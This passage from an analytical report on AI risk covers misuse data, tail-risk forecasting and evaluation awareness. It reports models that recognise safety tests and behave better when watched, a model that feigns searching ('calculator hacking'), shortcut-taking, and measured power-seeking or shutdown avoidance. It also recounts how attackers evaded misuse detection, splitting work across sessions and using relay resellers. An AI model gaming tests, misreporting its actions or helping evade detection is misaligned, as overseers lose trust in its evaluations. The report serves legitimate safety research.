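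Sorting conversations by topic also hides misuse that is in the sample, because a phishing email counts as writing and a question about poisons counts as seeking information. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) adds a label for what each conversation produced, but the label can't show what the user did with that output.

### What developers catch

Account bans seem an obvious measure of misuse. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The number fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025 update), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (January 2026 update) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update).

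The number of criminals using Claude probably didn't rise nearly eightfold in six months, as the number of bans did. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude in countries where it offers no service, and it doesn't break down the published total by reason. Some bans are mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 for every 100 appeals, compared with 3 in the previous six months. Anthropic published these figures without the total number of accounts, so readers can't use them to calculate what share of accounts it banned.

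A narrower count, of accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, is more informative. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes an analysis of 832 such accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. If these 832 were all the accounts Anthropic banned for this reason, they would equal fewer than 1 in 1,700 of its bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

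Developers also publish case studies of misuse, which have the opposite bias to usage studies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not typical. Usage studies therefore describe the middle of the distribution and case studies its upper end, with little evidence about the range between them.

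Even among these selected cases, the harm varies widely. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to write social media posts, most of which drew little or no visible response. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, but its test launch appears to have failed. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them used Claude while breaking into a software vendor and took data from thousands of the vendor's customer organisations.

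OpenAI and Anthropic have described AI's effect on attackers differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which counts more than 40 disrupted networks since February 2024, found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities. Anthropic reported a year later that individuals had sustained campaigns of a kind that until recently would have required many skilled operators, each against many victims. The two findings are compatible because an old method becomes more dangerous when more people can use it.

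None of this is enough to estimate how much AI use is misuse. Even for well-documented crimes such as scams and blackmail, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

### What detection misses

A developer can only ban users whose misuse it detects. The Yemeni group split its work across many sessions so that no single one revealed its purpose. A Russian procurement manager buying goods for military customers sent price enquiries and supplier searches that individually looked mundane.

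Automated detection works best when the harmful material is already known. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child-safety cases, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against known abuse images. There is no comparable database of intentions, which matters in biology because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the same information can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's filters were designed to stop novices from making known weapons, so they let through two projects on venoms and toxins.

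Misuse can also involve several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so each developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian scam network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. One reseller of access to Claude built a system that used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, its developer normally can't see how it is used.

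Accounts also correspond poorly to the people using them. An account that drafted a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A Russian team that developed software for attack drones had nine accounts, but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. After Anthropic banned the relay operator's accounts, the operator regained access within days.

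These gaps probably distort the picture most for the worst cases. As Anthropic points out, someone who openly states a malicious aim is probably not very sophisticated. Skilled attackers can hide their aims, so the people developers catch are likely to be more careless than those they miss.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, contains the most direct attempt to compare harm with use. Analysts at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They estimated that incidents involving the most advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. By 2025, their incident index had reached 3.77 times its 2023 level and their usage index 19.26 times. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to

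3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.196

of their earlier level, a decline of about 80%.

The incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's moderation actions, notices from the public and child-safety reports
- Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI

The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. The analysts divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results, counting business spending twice.

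An "incident" in this index can therefore be an injury, an accusation or misuse that a company's safety team stopped. A ban that stops a fraud raises the index just as a completed fraud might. Companies that invest more in detection also find more violations, so the true rate could be falling faster than the index suggests. But journalists may stop reporting AI failures as they become routine, and the analysts suspect that growing underreporting has a large effect on the AI Incident Database. Such underreporting would make the rate appear to fall even if nothing had improved.

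To test the result, the analysts recalculated it leaving out one series at a time. The ratio for 2025 ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its 2023 level. They then removed two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits. In that version, the incident index rose to 145.8 times its starting level because the companies had published so little data for 2023. The analysts reasonably dismiss that figure as an artefact, but it also means that the decline since 2023 depends heavily on press reports and court filings.

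Missing data also affect the main figures. The incident index rises from 3.77 to 5.94 when the AI Incident Database is excluded. The index therefore can't be a simple average of four complete series, because removing one of four positive numbers that average 3.77 can't raise the average above 5.03.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also compares some of the series directly.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Final ratio, as a share of the starting ratio |
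|---|---|---|---|
| Full indices, 2023–2025 | 3.77 times | 19.26 times | 19.6% |
| Public incidents and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 2 times | 25 times | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | about 3 times | 25 times | 12.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation and ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 87.5% |

Only the last row compares incidents and use at the same company, and it shows a much smaller improvement, though over one year instead of two. The direction of the overall trend is probably right, because use has grown so quickly, but the 80% figure is very uncertain.

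The same paper argues that the worst single losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a few hundred dollars. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search results that had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. According to the paper, some of the wrongful death suits now before the courts could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

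As with data breaches, more incidents would tend to raise the largest loss even if AI were no more dangerous. With a tail exponent of 1.2, 3.77 times as many incidents would make the typical largest loss about three times as big. The rise from a refund to tens of millions is far greater. However, the paper's cases were selected as illustrations, and the later sums are allegations or guesses about settlements. Air Canada's chatbot also gave its bad advice in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably didn't run on a comparable model.

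The company behind the analysis has a commercial interest in both trends, because a falling incident rate makes AI look insurable and increasingly extreme incidents make insurance look necessary. The paper's many co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, although co-authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. To the company's credit, a detailed appendix explains the method and most of the weaknesses described here.

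Even with these doubts, this is the clearest illustration so far of how an average can improve while the extremes get worse. An 80% fall in incidents per use doesn't mean an 80% fall in harm per use, because the average incident could become more harmful. If it became 5.1 times as harmful, harm per use would return to its original level, and total harm would be 19 times as high because use had grown 19-fold.

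### A model of users and harm

A simple model shows how this can happen. For each kind of misuse,

expected yearly harm = users × share with harmful intent × share of those able to act × chance of success × severity

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a billion users. One in a thousand wants to commit petty fraud, and one in a hundred million wants to cause a catastrophe. Better safeguards then cut the success rate of fraud by 80%, while a more capable model raises the share of would-be mass attackers who can act from 0.1% to 0.5%.

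| | Fraud, before | Fraud, after | Catastrophe, before | Catastrophe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with harmful intent | 1 million | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Share able to act | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of success in a year | 20% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Severity | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly harm | $100 million | $20 million | $100 million | $500 million |

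The number of successful crimes falls by 80%, from about 100,000 a year to 20,000, but expected harm rises from $200 million to $520 million. A rise from 0.1% to 0.18% in the share of would-be mass attackers able to act is enough to cancel the entire benefit of the safeguards. The records would probably show only the improvement, because even with expected harm at $520 million, there is a 95% chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe.

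The result depends on the cost of the rare event, as in the first invented example. If that event cost $1 billion instead of $100 billion, expected harm would fall from $101 million to $25 million. The result also depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and how much AI helps them, and the usage data measure neither. A later section covers expert estimates of that help.

Multiplying averages across all users can overstate the danger as badly as ignoring the tail understates it. In the "before" columns, about a million people have harmful intent, roughly half of them are able to act and a fifth of those succeed. The harm they intend averages about $1 million per person. Multiplying these figures gives an expected harm of $100 billion a year, 500 times the correct answer, because the calculation treats the would-be mass attackers as if they were as capable as the fraudsters. An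 analyst has to calculate each group's harm separately and add the results.

The factors within a group also depend on one another. A trained virologist may be able to make a dangerous virus, but that matters to this calculation only if the virologist also wants to release it. The calculation should therefore use the share of people with harmful intent who have the ability, which could be much lower or higher than the share of all users who have it. A more capable model could also lead more people to intend harm, since some may consider an attack only once it seems feasible.

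Threat reports help with parts of this model. They show that people with harmful intent exist, and sometimes what those people can do. They are less informative about success, because a developer can see a request for attack code but may never learn whether the code worked. They are least informative about severity, which depends on events outside the developer's systems.

### Few offenders or few large losses?

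If a small group does most of the harm, finding and stopping that group might be enough. This has worked to some extent with other dual-use goods and services. In 2000, the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms reported that 1.2% of licensed gun dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns traced to active dealers in 1998. Some of those dealers had more guns traced to them because they sold more, and police don't trace every gun, but the figures still helped inspectors decide which dealers to inspect.

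Internet abuse can be similarly concentrated. In November 2008, internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled large networks of spam-sending computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, then recovered within months as the spammers moved elsewhere. Closing a reseller of access to AI models can likewise cut off many customers at once, but the biology reseller was back within days.

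Concentration of offences among a few offenders is different from a heavy tail in severity. If ten of 1,000 scammers commit 9,000 of the group's 10,000 frauds each year, and every fraud costs the victim $1,000, severity has no tail. Investigators can identify those ten from their past activity, and stopping them removes 90% of the harm.

If 1,000 attackers each strike once, and the losses they cause follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.2, the worst 1% of attacks account for nearly half of the expected harm, even though every attacker is equally active. Nobody knows in advance whose attack will be among the worst, so stopping any ten attackers removes only 1% of the expected harm. It may be more useful to limit the damage that any single attack can do, for example by ensuring that one stolen password doesn't give access to the records of a thousand companies.

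The evidence on AI doesn't yet show how much of the harm comes from a few offenders or from the most severe attacks, because developers don't publish how much harm each offender or attack caused. The distribution also depends on whether losses are counted by intrusion or by victim. The theft from the software vendor's customers was one intrusion by one attacker with thousands of victims, so it could be counted as a single very large loss or as thousands of smaller losses caused by the same offender.

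### The Binance theft

The largest recent loss with a possible link to AI is the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. Binance says the thieves prepared for months. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Binance has since replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). That protects its customers but doesn't mean it recovered the money from the thieves.

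Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance theft. In *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, published the day after the theft and before Binance released its findings, Sinkewicz (2026) reported Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees' reliance on AI to write software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

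Segal's account fits the earlier history of such thefts. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI also linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after compromising a developer's computer at its wallet software supplier. They had no known help from a hijacked AI tool, so thefts of more than a billion dollars were possible without one, although the Binance theft was about four times as large.

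The share of the $6.34 billion attributable to AI depends on what would have happened without the tool. If the thieves would have had a 90% chance of taking the same amount without it, the tool added about $0.6 billion to the expected loss. If they would have had only a 10% chance, it added about $5.7 billion. Binance's account of the steps they took can't settle this, because it describes only the method that worked.

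The theft also doesn't fit the model of users and harm, because the thieves took over an AI tool that Binance's staff used for ordinary work and didn't need to be legitimate users themselves. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker similarly used a stolen access key to run Claude for about three weeks at another organisation's expense. An assessor who looked only for customers with harmful intent would have missed both cases.

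## Why can testing miss failures that appear when millions of people use a model?

Records of misuse come too late to inform the decision to release a model, so developers test it first. A typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model receives billions. Even if the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send, a test of that size can miss failures that will happen every day after release.

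Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce about 3 million failures.

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in those 1,000 tests. In a million queries, its chance of appearing at least once is

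1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and in ten million queries it is almost certain to appear. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

For the most dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, even one failure in a billion might be too many. Testers would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

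### Replaying real conversations

Developers can run more tests than they used to, and they can get realistic prompts from past users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a real conversation with an older model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the tools it used. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often users will see them.

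OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. But many rates barely changed between models, and across all 20 categories the replays did no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

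The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4, the newest model, involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which engineers can probably fix.

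But better engineering won't make the sample large enough to catch very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 12,500 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

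Replaying conversations is a careful form of average-use assessment that works well for finding common faults. OpenAI recommends using it alongside red-teaming and tests aimed at rare dangers.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

A language model's output is partly random, so it might refuse a request 999 times and grant it once. Someone who tries the request only once will probably record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead measured the probability that each query produces the harmful output. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Measuring it reveals near misses, such as a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 that the model refused when the tester tried it.

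Their forecast uses the near misses in a small test to estimate how bad the worst queries will be in a much larger set:

1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores can never produce a probability above 1.
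3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the fraction of all queries that score at least as high. This is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth-highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

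Extreme value theory predicts the straight line if the highest scores behave like those of the Gumbel family.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth-highest is 1 in a million, and the points for the top ten queries lie exactly on a line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds about 0.41 to the highest score, and the forecasts for larger numbers of queries follow from this rate.

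| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

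To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from separate sets of up to 90,000. For a third kind of forecast, the chance of at least one harmful output, they simulated up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the same pool. The forecasts covered sets up to about three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

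They also tried a simpler method, fitting a log-normal distribution to the results for all the test queries and calculating the extremes from it. Both methods start from the same tests, but the tail method uses at most 10% of the results. When forecasting the highest elicitation probability, the tail method was too low 34% of the time, while the log-normal method was too low 72% of the time and usually by a larger margin. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so neither is ideal, but a forecast that is too low is more dangerous because it gives a developer false confidence.

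The table shows the size of the errors, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal fitted to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tests | 20-fold | 300-fold |

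The log-normal does badly because its shape comes from the ordinary queries, which the model refuses almost every time. A modest error in that shape becomes enormous far out in the tail. The second row shows this most clearly, because there the log-normal is used to predict how often users will send a query that works, say, half the time, when no query in the test came close. This is some of the best evidence that a description of a model's typical behaviour can badly understate its rare failures, even when the tester has measured that behaviour accurately.

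The tail method is still far from precise. Most of its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 50-fold, so some errors must have been very large. The method fits a line to only ten points, so one unusual query can noticeably change the slope.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues also used a stand-in for harm, such as the probability of one particular sentence, because they could calculate it without generating thousands of replies. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale word appeared anywhere in the text. Those forecasts were more accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But a telltale word does not prove that a reply would help anyone cause harm, and estimating damage from the frequency of bad replies requires other evidence, which a later section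 discusses.

As well as misuse, Jones and colleagues studied whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions of the kind a company might give an AI assistant, then used multiple-choice questions to see whether any led the model to do either. Their forecasts of how many would do so had an average error of 11-fold with the tail method and more than 12,000-fold with the log-normal method. On some other measures in this experiment, which averaged over several questions, the two methods performed about equally well.

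All the models in these experiments date from 2024. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, only half of the six between 1,000 tests and a billion queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but they couldn't check this because it would have required generating millions or billions of queries.

### Asking the same question thousands of times

A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of any harmful answer may be much higher than the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this broader probability. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. The requests were direct, with no tricks to get around safety training. An automated judge decided whether each reply was harmful.

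| Model | Requests answered harmfully in a single reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one reply per request would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B about equally safe, but after 10,000 replies Llama has answered noticeably more of the requests. Rankings based on a single reply can therefore mislead a company choosing between models.

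The judge's mistakes could inflate the right-hand column. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, about 63% of requests would seem to have a harmful answer after 10,000 replies, even from a perfectly safe model. The judge was probably more accurate than that, at least for Olmo. If all of Olmo's apparent failures were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. That rate could not explain Llama's 74%, but the judge may make more mistakes with some models than with others. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. Measuring failures that occur once in a million replies requires a judge that raises false alarms less often than that.

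Generating 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, and much rarer failures need far more. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies much more often, sample replies from the copy, and then correct for the alteration. If h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is the average over the sampled replies of

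h × (probability of the reply under the original model) / (probability of the reply under the altered copy)

For example, suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy does so half the time. In 500 replies, the original has only a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, while the copy produces about 250. The original is on average 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, so each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's true rate.

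The altered copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the copy with the original and searching for the blend that gave the most stable estimates. Their method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

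The researchers could check these estimates only against 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which provide little information about probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Some estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. Nobody could confirm that figure by sampling, so it depends entirely on the altered copy being a good guide to the original model. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which developers have but outside testers of commercial models usually don't.

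Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A tester who used only the original wording would have considered that request safe, but real users will phrase it in many ways.

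Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to a test set and used them to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, which stood in for new queries. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request in the larger group also had a version in the test set, and the larger group was only a little more than twice the size. After release, users will send requests that no tester has thought of in any wording.

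An attacker can also repeat a request until it works. If a request succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, someone who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The developer may notice and ban the account, so repeated attempts are more dangerous when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

### When the test set lacks a whole kind of input

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Even then, a small sample may contain none of the rare type of query that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that makes up one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred. If the test included none, its ten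 highest scores would all come from ordinary prompts, and a line through them would not predict scores on the dangerous prompts. The same problem arises when everyday losses and disasters have different causes.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the tail method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

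That result is more worrying because the method tends to overestimate. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 value, but on the logarithmic scale it uses, the highest score is on average somewhat rarer than that, so the fitted line rises too fast. This tendency may explain why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low, and it makes all eleven forecasts being too low harder to attribute to chance. An offensive first word is a mild failure, but the result shows that real people's prompts can be less predictable than prompts a model wrote for an experiment.

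If ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small group that represents the test and a large group that represents later use. They use the small group to forecast the worst results in the large group, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

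In one experiment, users tried to make a model reveal a password it had been told to keep secret. The most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A new training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 (roughly eightfold for the error itself), compared with less than 6 for training the model simply to leak less. In another experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training.

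A model could also become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In a version of the password experiment without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by adjusting a task's score only if doing so would lower the risk. With that rule, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

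Such a large drop could mean that the model had become safer, or only that it had learned to do well on the measurement, which covered just the first word of each reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, sometimes later in the reply, and the trained model never did. This is good evidence that training stopped the fairly common leaks, but zero leaks in 8,064 replies rules out only rates above about 1 in 2,700.

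On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the method is untested on the most capable models. It also needs a large sample of the dangerous inputs during training, which developers can collect for known attacks but not for attacks invented after release.

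Ordinary use also changes after testing. People find new tasks for a more capable model, connect it to new tools and ask about events that hadn't happened when the developer tested it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was on the market than from one model to the next. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This could give early warning of gradual changes, but it would help less against an attack that works the first time someone tries it.

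### Models that recognise tests

A larger test reduces chance errors, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it's being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each set of traditional tests as tests, but also 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment evaluation in its written reasoning in 27% of cases in tests for scheming, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

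A model's written reasoning may reveal only some of the cases in which it recognizes a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72% and 11%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months.

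In the worst case, tests could be almost worthless if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about ten tests in a set of 1,000 then show how it behaves in real use. If it passes all 1,000, its true failure rate could still be as high as 30%, at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% if it had recognised none of them.

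There is some evidence that models behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete with an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used an artificial task, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

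Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, such as meeting a warning or restriction partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test measured changed the results substantially, although telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. A false description of the test's aim pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

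These findings are compatible with peralice's, because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also contained a clue about what the benchmark measured. A model may look safer than it is if it guesses a test's purpose correctly, or more dangerous if it guesses wrongly, so developers can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed safety margin to every result.

Testers would need to measure how awareness of being tested affects each model, which is difficult. When Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits, they found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those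 choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse.

Models mostly don't recognise replayed conversations as tests, because the conversations come from real users, but these conversations contain hardly any situations in which a catastrophe could begin. Testers usually have to invent such situations, and models are good at recognising invented scenarios. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, replayed conversations and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each. Combining these methods can reveal more failures than any one of them would, but it does not supply the large sample of realistic, dangerous situations that a developer would need to measure the rarest failures directly.

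## How do insurers estimate losses that past averages do not show?

Until the early 1990s, most insurers priced hurricane cover from past claims, even though few hurricanes had struck Florida for about two decades. Actuarial Review's *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* points out that the coastal population was growing rapidly during this period. Even a perfect record of past losses would therefore have reflected a time when there were fewer houses on the coast to damage.

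### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on 24 August 1992. It caused about $15.5 billion in insured losses and made 11 insurance companies insolvent, according to Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*. AXA XL's *Remembering Hurricane Andrew's lessons, 30 years later* cites the Insurance Information Institute's count of at least 16 insolvencies. The insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims unpaid, worth $500 million in total (PropertyCasualty360, 2007).

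Insurers had expected far less. According to Insurance & Technology, people in the industry had come to think of $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost them. Like Taleb's levee planner, they had taken the worst loss they remembered and added a margin. The costliest recent storm, Hurricane Hugo, had caused $4 billion in insured losses in 1989, but it landed near Charleston, South Carolina, and the Miami area had nearly four times Charleston's population.

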